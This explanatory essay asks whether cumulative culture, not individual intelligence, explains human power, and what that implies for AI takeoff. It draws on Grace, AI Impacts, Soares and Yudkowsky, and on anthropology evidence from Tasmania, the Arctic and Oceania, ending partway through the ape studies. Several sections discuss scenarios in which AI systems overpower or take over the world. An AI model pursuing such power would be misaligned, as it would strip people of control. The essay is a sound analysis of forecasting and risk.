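# Cumulative culture as the source of human power, and whether automating human contributions would produce an AI takeoff

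## The claim about culture and the forecast built on it

Cumulative culture is the knowledge, tools and practices that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Anthropologists and psychologists use the idea to explain why humans have antibiotics and spacecraft while other apes have neither. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams gives the example of a kayak, which nobody, however clever, could design from scratch. Kayak builders learn the craft from older builders, who learned it from others, and now and then somebody makes a change worth keeping. Stewart-Williams calls this the ratchet effect, since each gain tends to hold and the next person starts from there.

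Many anthropologists think that human technological power comes mainly from the shared knowledge a society has built up in minds, writings, tools and institutions, and much less from the intelligence of individuals. The best-known advocate of this view, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argues in *What makes us smart* (2023) that larger, more diverse and better-connected networks of minds innovate faster, and that their innovations make each person smarter in turn. For example, someone who grows up with counting systems and fractions can solve problems that they couldn't have solved without them. On this view, a population is a collective brain, a single system that invents and retains ideas. Its power depends on its size, how well connected its members are and how well they copy one another.

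The cultural view of human power matters to a dispute about what forecasters call takeoff, a period in which AI raises the pace of technological or economic change far above its past rate. In one familiar account, a single system passes human intelligence and soon afterwards overpowers everybody else. That account assumes that humans dominate other species because each human is smarter, so a still smarter system would dominate humans. If human power has a different source, the account needs a different justification. But the cultural view also suggests another way takeoff could happen, in which AI does more and more of the work by which people add to the stock of culture.

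### Alice and Bob

Katja Grace is the lead researcher of AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI is likely to develop. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) illustrates the claim by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Grace writes that intelligence probably produced much of Bob's power, but that it was the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, and hardly Bob's own.

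Besides having more knowledge, Bob lives among far more people, who coordinate far better. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting of several tribes with some trade, while Bob has banks, instant messages and the internet. Grace leaves open whether all of this ultimately comes from invention, since she only needs to show that individual intelligence is not the source.

Alice and Bob differ enormously in what they inherit, so we should expect inheritance to decide the outcome. Their comparison leaves open whether intelligence could bring huge advantages among people who share the same stock. Grace denies this too. She argues that geniuses today live much like other people today, and cites a rough estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. This evidence is weaker because income measures what people take out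 of the shared stock, and a mathematician whose theorem every phone relies on may earn less than a dentist. The forecasts about AI depend on what people put in.

Grace cites Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* as the standard reference for the premise, but says she has not read it and does not see how the claim could be false. Alice and Bob therefore illustrate the claim rather than test it. A test requires cases where culture is lost or grows while people's brains stay the same.

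Grace infers from this premise that a machine that merely matched a human mind, without accumulated culture, should do about as well as a genius in the Stone Age, which is hardly better than an animal: "A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes." Grace also infers that a machine with that culture and twice the intelligence of any person would get a larger share of the technology that everyone else can already buy, rather than technology that is twice as good, because each individual adds almost nothing to the total and doubling that contribution still adds very little.

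Grace's historical example is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the involvement of John von Neumann, a mathematician whose colleagues thought him almost superhumanly quick, "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Grace argues that people who expect a slightly superhuman system to produce better weapons than such a project have confused a person with a society and are off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She allows that particular people may have cut the work substantially, but suspects this was truer of the people who ran things than of the scientists.

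### How to measure a jump

Much of the argument over takeoff is about whether AI will bring a sudden jump, and AI Impacts has tried to make that question measurable. In its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a human mind can), a discontinuity is a single advance that pushes a measure of progress well above its earlier trend. Its size is the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain.

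AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives a worked example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new device now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

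By this measure, large jumps happen, but not often. AI Impacts chose 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps and found at least one large discontinuity in 15 of them. Only ten events produced a large discontinuity that broke clearly from a well-formed trend. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in explosive energy per unit of weight. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contain no discontinuity of even ten years.

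Power that comes from a shared stock of knowledge can still arrive suddenly. The nuclear bomb, which came out of Grace's own example of a society-sized effort, was the largest jump in weaponry. Anyone who expects AI to bring no jump therefore needs reasons beyond the cultural view.

AI Impacts leaves the first step up from zero out of its count. The number of Xootr scooters in the world went from none to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress under the formula. Every new thing has one such step, and the group treats these steps separately. One objection is that AGI might be such a step, with a new and valuable trait that starts out high. The group replies that a trait important enough to transform the economy would also cause a jump in some broader measure that people had already been improving, such as the ability to turn resources into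 profit. The beginning of cumulative culture may also have been a step from nothing to something, which would make it poor evidence about what happens when one more contributor joins a process already under way.

Progress can also speed up enormously without a large jump. Shortly after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. Yet the biggest discontinuity AI Impacts found in the record was 25 years' worth of progress, and no discontinuity reaches ten years when measured against a single straight trend through all the records. Feedback loops, in which a process's output speeds up the process, can have the same effect. AI Impacts notes that AI which helps to build better AI would "not strictly be a discontinuity", since each step would come only a little faster than the last, although it might feel much like one to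 the people living through it.

### The forecast, step by step

Put as a numbered argument, the forecast runs as follows.

1. Human technological power comes mainly from the shared stock of knowledge.
2. People add to the stock through identifiable kinds of work: finding problems, having ideas, testing, checking, recording, teaching and applying. Together these are the human contributions.
3. AI can take over this work piece by piece. The fraction that AI does, measured in human time, is the automated share.
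4. The stock grows faster as the automated share rises.
5. A faster-growing stock brings better AI, which raises the automated share again.
6. Technological change can therefore speed up greatly with no single jump.

Only the last line is a matter of logic, and it holds only if the quantities in the earlier lines are large enough. The rest is empirical. Whether power comes from the stock is a question for anthropology and history. The list of kinds of work is partly a definition, but it also rests on the factual assumption that nothing essential is missing. Grace mentions one thing that may be missing, which is the thinking embodied in a factory by the people who built it. Much of that thinking may not be in any document, and even the owner might be unable to write it down. Such contributions are harder to hand to a machine that learned from text.

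People can check task by task whether AI can take over the work in pieces. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system at the far end of this process. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks on its own, as a smart employee would, and it can order materials and direct experiments although it has no body. Such a system would do most of the work on the list. The forecast requires only that the automated share keep rising, not that this system exist from the start.

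The hardest of these questions is how much each increase in automation speeds up progress, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that AI does its share of the work on each addition to the stock instantly, and that the people it frees move to work AI cannot yet do. If *s* is the automated share, the same people now make additions 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. A share of 50% doubles the pace, 90% multiplies it by 10 and 99% by 100. Going from nothing to 10% makes progress only 11% faster, whereas going from 89% to 99% makes it 11 times as fast. Steady automation can therefore have little effect on the pace of progress for a long time and then a very large one.

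The main objection follows from the same formula. If 5 of the 100 hours can't be automated, the pace can rise at most twentyfold, however fast everything else becomes. Such a bottleneck may be a clinical trial, a building permit or the months an organisation takes to change its habits. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress that a long causal chain runs from a more capable AI to an effect on society, and that benefits and risks arrive only when people deploy the technology. In their view, the delay comes more from applying knowledge than from finding it.

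The formula also has a problem as the share nears 100%. The predicted speed goes to infinity, which only means that something other than human hours, such as computing power or laboratory equipment, has become the limit. If AI took over the last few pieces of human work all at once, the pace could jump. The forecast of a smooth speed-up therefore assumes that AI takes them over one at a time, or that the next limit takes effect soon after.

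Grace and AI Impacts are both skeptical of the loop in which better technology leads to better AI. Grace points out that technology already helps to improve technology, and no explosion has followed. AI Impacts adds that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. This is a fair reason to ask for numbers before believing in a fast loop, but a weaker reason to expect a slow one. People still did most of the thinking in every earlier loop, and the forecast is about what happens as they do less and less of it.

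### One system and a great many

The cultural premise leads to two conclusions that can sound contradictory. An AI somewhat smarter than a person gains little from that alone, just as the Manhattan Project still took years with von Neumann working on it. But a very large number of AI contributors speeds up the growth of everyone's shared knowledge.

The two claims are compatible, and in a simple case both follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose 100,000 people in a field do equally good work. One AI that works twice as well as any of them adds 0.002% to the field's labour, too little to notice. A million AIs that each work only as well as one of these people make the labour eleven times as large. Discoveries would clearly increase too, even though no single AI is exceptional, but by a smaller factor, because contributors duplicate one another's work and wait on the same bottlenecks. Estimating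 how much the extra labour would yield requires models of economic growth.

Grace writes that her argument leaves open the possibility that many AI systems whose combined abilities exceed those of a large workforce could make great progress. She calls the quantity of new cognitive labour an empirical question. Systems that add up to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over the world, she writes, but systems that add up to a million present-day civilisations probably could. The philosopher Neil Levy similarly argues that AIs which rely on processing power alone, without culture, are unlikely to outcompete people intellectually, but he adds that nothing prevents AIs from having culture.

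The weak point is the phrase "a single AI". Unlike von Neumann, who was one person thinking at one speed, an AI system can be run as a hundred thousand copies, or much faster than a brain works, and its output should then be counted as that of many people. The deflationary conclusion applies to a system with roughly the output of one person, not to a data centre running many such systems. AI Impacts doubts that this ease of copying would itself cause a jump, because all software is easy to copy and a new product usually replaces many copies of something only slightly worse. Copying would amplify a jump that had some other cause. This answer depends on each generation of AI improving only modestly on the last, which is the point in dispute.

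Grace also expects AI systems to sell their labour into the economy rather than hoard what they discover, much as a household sells its work instead of building a separate civilisation. Most of the wages would go to the systems' owners, while everyone would get the ideas. The comparison with a household seems right for one system, but a company with a million copies can keep its discoveries to itself, as firms already do with trade secrets. To the extent that it does, the shared stock of knowledge would grow more slowly than the company's private stock.

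### Grace's concession and Soares's reply

Grace argues that connection with a community matters more than individual intelligence, but she concedes that AI may be better at connection too. Her best guess is that AI systems will "easily do better than humans" at drawing information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. If so, they might be in an even stronger position than the picture of the lone genius suggests, and she grants that correcting the mistake about human success may make little difference to the argument for AI risk.

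The rest of her case depends on access. Bob's power varies enormously with whether anyone employs, pays or listens to him, and people may choose to give AI systems few such openings. AI systems may also lack knowledge that humans pick up by living among other humans. These restraints are real, but people can remove them. An employer who wants the benefit of AI labour has a strong reason to let the AI read the files and talk to the staff.

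Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, answered the essay in a single tweet and said that a fuller answer would probably never come. His reply to the whole group of arguments about whether AI could overpower humanity was that "ribosomes show that cognition-bound superpowers exist". A ribosome is the molecular machine in living cells that builds proteins from genetic instructions. His argument is presumably that physics plainly permits machinery far beyond human engineering, since nature contains it, and that people lack the understanding to build such machinery more than they lack the materials. On this view, a mind that understood enough could have such powers.

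Ribosomes are good evidence that there is much room above the human level in the areas that count, which answers one of Grace's doubts. They don't address her point about the size of the effort. Evolution produced ribosomes through an immense amount of trial and error, without any thinking, so they cannot show that thinking alone would reach that level, or that one system would reach it before a society of people and AI tools did.

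Soares also made a claim in the tweet that bears more directly on culture, denying that humans can "stack into superintelligent corps", meaning that the members of a company add up to a superhuman mind. This is surely right for some tasks, as a footnote of Grace's shows. If the best mathematicians can solve problems up to a ninth level of difficulty and nobody can solve a tenth, then society can't either, and the first AI that does so passes the best human and all of humanity at once. On other tasks, such as building an atomic bomb, large groups have done what no individual could have. Which kind of task dominates in science and engineering is probably the most important open question between the two sides.

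### The rival picture

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher at the institute, later wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose online supplement presents the opposing view at greater length. There, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that intelligence has thresholds, as nuclear fission does. If each neutron in a lump of uranium releases slightly less than one further neutron on average, the reaction dies out. Adding a little more uranium can push that average above one and cause a runaway reaction, even though the ingredients are the same. Human brains, it continues, are much like chimpanzee brains but three or four times larger, and that was enough to produce a vast difference in ability. It suggests that some missing piece, perhaps long-term memory or the ability to design better AIs, could do the same for a machine and put it far ahead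 of its rivals.

On this picture, one system could advance faster than society because progress depends on the quality of the mind, and the mind can improve itself. On the cultural picture, a system that good would still have to make or acquire an enormous number of separate discoveries, many of which depend on experiments. Yet the two views overlap. Yudkowsky and Soares name the ability to communicate as one possible cause of the human leap, and say that nobody knows which change was decisive. Their chain reaction also fits the accelerating forecast if it is read as describing a whole economy, in which each improvement in AI leads to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size. The two sides then disagree about whether the reaction takes place inside one system or laboratory, or across millions of contributors who publish, sell and copy.

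Where the speed-up happens matters for politics, since a leap inside one laboratory could give decisive power to whoever controls it, while a general speed-up would advance many parties together. It matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, which does not depend on a fast takeoff, though they think one is fairly likely. They expect the same outcome at either speed if AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. Even if the cultural view is entirely correct, it is a reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman machine would suddenly take over, but not a reason to think people would stay in charge if AI gradually came to do most of the work that made humans powerful.

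## Stranded explorers and lost tools in Tasmania

European and American explorers have often starved in places where local people lived well. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) treat these disasters as natural experiments. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals and every reason to use it, but nobody had taught them how to live there.

Their main example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to look for a sea route through the Arctic. Franklin had two ships, a select crew, an extensive library and food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When the food ran short, the men set out on foot, and they all died of starvation and scurvy, possibly made worse by lead from their tinned food. Yet the island has so much game that the name of its main harbour means "lots of fat", and the Netsilik, an Inuit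 people, had lived there for centuries.

The Inuit of that region relied on many techniques that a newcomer would be unlikely to guess. They made winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. No trees grow there, so they melted ice for water over soapstone lamps that burned seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter covered most of its breathing hole with snow, fixed a bit of down over the gap and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved.

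A warm forest can be just as deadly. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes how Isaac Strain, an American lieutenant, led 27 experienced frontiersmen into the jungle of Darien in Panama in 1854, against the advice of the local Cuna. When their fishhook broke, they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, hooks, weirs and canoes that the Cuna used every day. They ate toxic plants and a deadly toad. Separated groups fired guns to signal to each other, but nobody heard the shots because high-pitched sounds carry badly through forest. The Cuna used drums instead. Six men died before a British survey team with Cuna canoes and guides rescued the rest.

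These comparisons are confounded because a Netsilik hunter had not only inherited techniques but also practised them since childhood. Franklin's men were sick, and well over a hundred of them needed food in one place, many more than in a small Inuit camp. Perhaps they would have starved even with good instructions.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen provides a partial answer. He spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, about as long as Franklin's men had. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog sleds. He and his crew survived both winters and later became the first to sail the route Franklin had been looking for. So adults could learn enough in two years if they had teachers, although Amundsen's much smaller crew also had an easier task.

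A better test is a group that had experience of living in the Arctic but lost some of its knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older and more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit, an isolated group in northwest Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about forty years afterwards the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Without them, they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams. Boyd and colleagues stress that the Polar Inuit remembered these tools but could not work out how to make them. They failed despite a lifetime's experience of the Arctic and decades in which to try. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

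In all these cases, the people compared were about equally intelligent but had inherited different cultural knowledge. The comparisons are therefore well suited to showing that such knowledge matters, but they don't show how much a far more intelligent group would have worked out for itself. Starving explorers with a few months to live are also a poor guide to what thinking can achieve in comfortable conditions.

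### Knowledge that nobody can explain

Some inherited knowledge is hard to rediscover because even the people who use it can't say why it works. The best-known case is bitter cassava, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root, separate the liquid from the solids, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling the root removes the bitterness and prevents immediate sickness, but it leaves small amounts of cyanide that can do harm over many years. A cook who skipped the extra steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong for a long time. People who live on bitter cassava know that the raw root is poisonous, but personal experience could hardly teach them which steps protect against the slow poisoning.

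Traditional recipes in the Americas also call for wood ash in maize meal. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin that the body cannot otherwise get from maize, and so prevents the disease pellagra. Henrich reports that when researchers asked people why they added the ash, they said it was just their custom and not necessary. A clever cook who dropped every unexplained step would have made the family ill. Experiments that compare copying with reasoning can test how common such knowledge is, which a few striking recipes cannot show.

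### The Tasmanian toolkit

The Polar Inuit lost their tools in a single disaster, but the Tasmanians may have lost theirs slowly, over thousands of years of isolation. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the rising sea flooded the land bridge, leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) reports that by the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had the simplest technology of any people then known, with a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, string bags and sewn bark canoes.

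The archaeological record suggests that some of this difference came from loss. Bone tools appear in Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools disappeared soon after. Fish supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat in the Tasmanian diet between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, but by 3,800 years ago fish bones had vanished from sites all over the island. Europeans later found that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. While these losses occurred, Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer, so there was no general decline in craftsmanship.

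Henrich assumes that the Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else. He argues that they lost tools because the sea cut them off from most of the people they could have learned from. To show how fewer learners could lead to worse tools, he built a mathematical model of a single skill passing from one generation to the next.

### How the model works

1. Everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
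2. Copying is imperfect. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount *a*, the copying loss.
3. The attempts vary, by an amount *b*. Through luck or experiment, a few learners end up better than the person they copied.
4. The best of the new generation becomes the one whom the next generation copies.

Suppose that *N* people learn from one another. The more people there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and in Henrich's model the best person stands above the average by *b* ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Everyone then copies that person, which changes the result by −*a* + 0.577*b* on average. The second part appears because the few lucky attempts pull the average above the typical copy. (The number 0.577 belongs to the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Henrich uses to describe the attempts.) Together these give the change in average skill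 per generation:

change in skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term always lowers average skill, and the second normally raises it. Suppose a skill is hard to copy, so that *a* is seven times *b*. The two terms then balance at about 616 learners (ln *N* = 6.42). With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 1.87*b* each generation. With 400, it falls by 0.43*b*, even though each learner is just as able and still copies the best person available.

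Easier skills need far fewer people to sustain them. A skill needs only 31 learners if *a* is four times *b*, but about 4,550 if *a* is nine times *b*. The same fall in numbers could therefore ruin one craft while another kept improving, as Tasmanian stone tools did. The model may also explain why lost skills did not come back. Somebody may well have reinvented a good fishhook, but in too small a population each round of copying would have lost part of the improvement until it was gone.

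There were about 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which puts *N* at about 1,000, or 800 without the elderly, who seldom take up new practices. A population of that size could keep the skill in the example and would lose only skills for which *a* is more than about 7.3 to 7.5 times *b*. Nobody had measured *a* and *b* for any of these crafts, so it is unknown whether bone tools or fishing nets were that hard to copy. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would measure them by experiment. The model therefore shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

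Adding learners also has a modest effect. Doubling *N* adds only 0.69*b* to the change per generation, whether *N* starts at 500 or at 5 million. Going from 4,000 learners to 8,000 makes the skill in the example improve 37% faster, and doubling the rate of improvement takes about 26,000. Better copying can also speed up improvement, and reducing *a* by *b* helps as much as having 2.7 times as many learners. If the growth of all knowledge followed this formula, a huge number of AI contributors would speed it up much less than one might expect from their number. But the formula describes one skill that people copy from one expert, whereas the economist Michael Kremer's growth model covers technology as a whole and makes its rate of growth proportional to population.

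### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) extend the argument from Tasmanian crafts to innovation in general. They write that innovations don't depend on heroic geniuses, just as a thought doesn't depend on one particular neuron. In their account, three factors from the 2004 model determine how fast a society innovates. The first is sociality, the number of people each person can learn from, which depends on connections as well as population. The second is transmission fidelity, or how accurately people copy, which rises as *a* falls. The third is transmission variance, or how much their attempts differ, which is *b* in the model.

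Higher fidelity reduces variance. Perfect copying would make both *a* and *b* zero, and nothing would improve. More variation produces more failures, but a society can still gain from it by recognising the rare success. Connections between people bring ideas together, but if everybody copies the same few successful people, there is less variety to combine. Muthukrishna and Henrich conclude that there is a best level of connection, and think real societies are still well below it.

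They trace most innovation to luck, small improvements and new combinations of old ideas. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some accidentally touched a hot stove, though he had already learned from a rubber company why harder rubber would be useful. Two or three people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, as Darwin and Wallace did with natural selection, presumably because they had all encountered the same earlier ideas.

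These stories fit the theory, but we would also expect them if it took able people to make use of the ingredients. Malthus's essays influenced both Darwin and Wallace, but very few of the many people who had read them thought of natural selection. Muthukrishna and Henrich rely here on famous cases, and they acknowledge that nobody had analysed a random set of innovations. Better evidence has to come from comparing many societies.

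### Fishing tools in the Pacific

Islands are good places for such a comparison because the sea limits who can learn from whom. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups at about the time Europeans first reached them. Kline and Boyd counted the tools and scored the complexity of each by its number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16.

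Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. At the extremes, Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tools, while Malekula, in what is now Vanuatu, had 1,100 people and 13. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tools. This is roughly the pattern Henrich's formula would suggest, with tools increasing much more slowly than population. With only ten cases, though, one or two unusual islands can change the result a lot.

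Farmers and herders show the same pattern. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 such groups, larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits.

The evidence on hunter-gatherers is less favourable to the population explanation. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) reviewed eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation. Only the Pacific study and a study of food producers supported population. Four found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, presumably because people whose food may run out put more effort into finding better ways to get it. More recently, *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) notes that several surveys of hunter-gatherers have found that risk predicts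 toolkits better than population density does.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the review in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They argue that the negative studies were wrong to use the census size of local groups, because the theory is about everyone who shares information. A band of 50 people who regularly meet their neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands, so its own size should not predict its tools. This is a good reason to give more weight to evidence from islands. But until somebody measures contact independently, defenders of the theory can also use this argument to explain away any negative result.

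Larger societies also have more specialists, who practise more than other people do. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation could produce the link between population and tools without Henrich's mechanism, and that neither of the two favourable studies controlled for it. But specialisation would still be a benefit of a larger population, so the objection counts more against the formula than against the broader claim that large societies know more.

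### What the Tasmanians really lost

The same critics dispute the Tasmanian case, which started the argument. They write that bone points are the only type of artefact archaeologists can show the Tasmanians gave up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After abandoning them, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and passed on long songs and stories. In Henrich's model the hardest skills should be lost first, so losing bone points while keeping baskets is the opposite of what it predicts. The two sides also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women had to pull through cold water as they swam.

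One archaeologist has also questioned the evidence that Tasmanians once fished, suggesting that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of seals that people butchered there. Henrich answers that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones stop. He adds that if the Tasmanians never fished, their failure to start is just as puzzling, because people on the opposite coast fished with nets, traps and hooks.

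Others have argued that Tasmanians gave things up for sensible reasons. Grease might keep out the cold and wet better than clothing, and seals might be a better source of food than fish. Henrich replies by pointing to Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which has a similar climate and lies ten degrees further south. Its people also hunted seals and birds, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears, sewn clothing and many bone tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in contact with the mainland. A comparison of 23 foraging peoples ranked the Tasmanians joint last for the complexity of their food-getting tools, tied with the Tiwi, who were also isolated, on two tropical islands off Australia.

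Henrich's comparison is persuasive evidence that such tools are useful in a cold, wet place, but it doesn't settle whether the Tasmanians once had them. Mainlanders could have invented or adopted many of their extra tools after the sea rose, so the Tasmanians may have lost little and just failed to keep up. That would still fit the theory that small populations improve slowly, but it would remove most of the evidence that they lose technology. One possible defence is that bone points were used to make warm clothes, as Henrich suspects. People who forgot the difficult craft of tailoring would then have had no more use for the points, even though the points were easy to make. This is hard to check because hardly any clothing survives from that long ago. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. The Polar Inuit are the better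 example of loss, since explorers met them while the tools were missing.

### Whom people copy

In Henrich's model, everyone learns from the single best person. Vaesen and colleagues object that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Simulations show that population size would make no difference if children learned only from their parents or always copied the most common method.

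Henrich and colleagues reply that people usually learn in two stages. Children start with their parents and later switch to someone better if they find one. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, most people say they learned their skills from a parent, yet young men learn to hunt elephants from famous elephant hunters. They also point out that the 2004 paper already covered a mix of the two kinds of learning. If a fraction *p* of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents, skill changes *p* times as fast as it would if everyone learned from the best person. Progress and decline are both slower, but the break-even population stays the same.

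The revised formula in this last reply gives no change when everyone copies a parent, so it assumes that copying a parent causes no loss on average. Parents have years to correct mistakes, but perfect teaching seems optimistic. If copying a parent were as lossy as copying an expert, and half of all learning came from each, the break-even population in the earlier example would rise from 616 to about 380,000. The importance of population size therefore depends heavily on how often people seek out the best teacher and how good ordinary teachers are.

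### Technologies whose parts depend on one another

The result also depends on how complexity is defined. For Henrich, a complex skill is hard to copy. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, instead define complexity by how much the parts of a technology affect one another. They represented a technology as a string of up to 50 parts, each with two possible forms. How well one part worked could depend on the forms of many others, so a single copying mistake might spoil a good design.

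They simulated populations of different sizes for 100 generations. Populations of 500 did better than populations of 10 when the parts were mostly independent. The advantage disappeared when each part depended on dozens of others, and in some settings even 10,000 people did no better than 10. The researchers say this happened because good designs got worse as people copied them, and because good designers were hard to tell from mediocre ones. When they let every learner find the single best designer, large populations regained their advantage in most settings.

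Henrich and colleagues reply that, with so many connections, almost any mistake turns a design into a random one, so no population could have built up such a technology. This seems right for the extreme settings. In practice, engineers avoid such designs by building machines from units that can change separately, so that a better tyre does not require a new engine. In technologies where everything affects everything else, adding people may achieve little.

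Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, make the wider complaint that researchers have hardly measured complexity. They list nine definitions that need not agree. For example, an automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is easier to use. They find no representative sample of technologies showing that complexity generally rises, and say that the usual evidence is a few impressive examples, such as smartphones and space shuttles. They also doubt that the evidence shows only humans make technologies that no individual could invent alone. The point about measurement is fair, but human power doesn't have to come from complexity. A simpler tool that does the same work is also progress, and Vaesen and Houkes suggest measuring efficiency or usefulness instead.

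### Paper planes

Laboratory experiments can vary group size while keeping everything else the same. In two of them, people with more examples to learn from did better at tasks such as tying knots, editing images and designing virtual fishing nets. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) found the opposite with paper planes. The 543 students either built eight planes in a row on their own or formed chains of eight generations, in which each person studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then built one.

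From the first generation to the last, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the one-model chains and 0.22 metres in the two-model chains, but fell by 0.23 metres in the four-model chains. Students working alone gained 1.38 metres, although they had eight attempts each, while students in the chains had one. The larger groups had every advantage the theory calls for, since they started with more varied planes and their best plane flew further, but their students copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that the students couldn't keep several planes in mind at once.

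The experiments' rules explain much of the disagreement. Where larger groups did better, people could see how well each example had performed and go straight to the best one. The paper-plane students had to study every plane, including the bad ones. Similarly, in the simulations of interdependent parts, larger populations helped mainly when learners could find the best design. A larger population produces better attempts, but it benefits only if somebody can easily identify them. This is the testing and checking work in the list of human contributions, and it can become a bottleneck when the supply of ideas grows faster than the capacity to judge them.

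### How groups are connected

Contact between groups plays a larger role in later models. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) describes several ways a larger population can help even if nobody seeks out the best teacher. More people have more ideas, and a tool is less likely to disappear when many people know how to make it. Contact also lets one group combine its tools with another's. So the link between population and toolkits may be real even where Henrich's mechanism is weak.

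Combining tools can also change how much a larger population helps. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models separate populations that develop their own tools, which migrants then bring together to make new ones. The number of tools rises with a power of the population, so a small increase in people can have a disproportionate effect, whereas in Henrich's model each doubling adds the same fixed amount. The results differ because newcomers who bring different tools give everyone else more to combine, while each extra person trying to improve the same fishhook soon adds less.

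## Experiments that compare copying with reasoning

Henrich's model of toolkits treats everyone as equally able, so it doesn't show how much individual ability contributes. Psychologists have tried to find out by comparing young children with other primates, and by giving people tasks in which they can copy but have little or nothing to reason about.

### Toddlers and apes

If humans are simply more intelligent than apes, a young child should do better than an ape at every kind of problem. If humans instead have a special talent for learning from each other, a child should at first be ahead only on social problems, and pull ahead on the rest after years of learning. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans.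 The physical tasks included tracking a reward as it changed places and using a stick to reach one. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and solving a problem after watching a person solve it.

The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right on the physical tasks, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes 33 to 36%. The chimpanzees beat the children at adding quantities and using the stick, but the children were better at judging causes before they acted.

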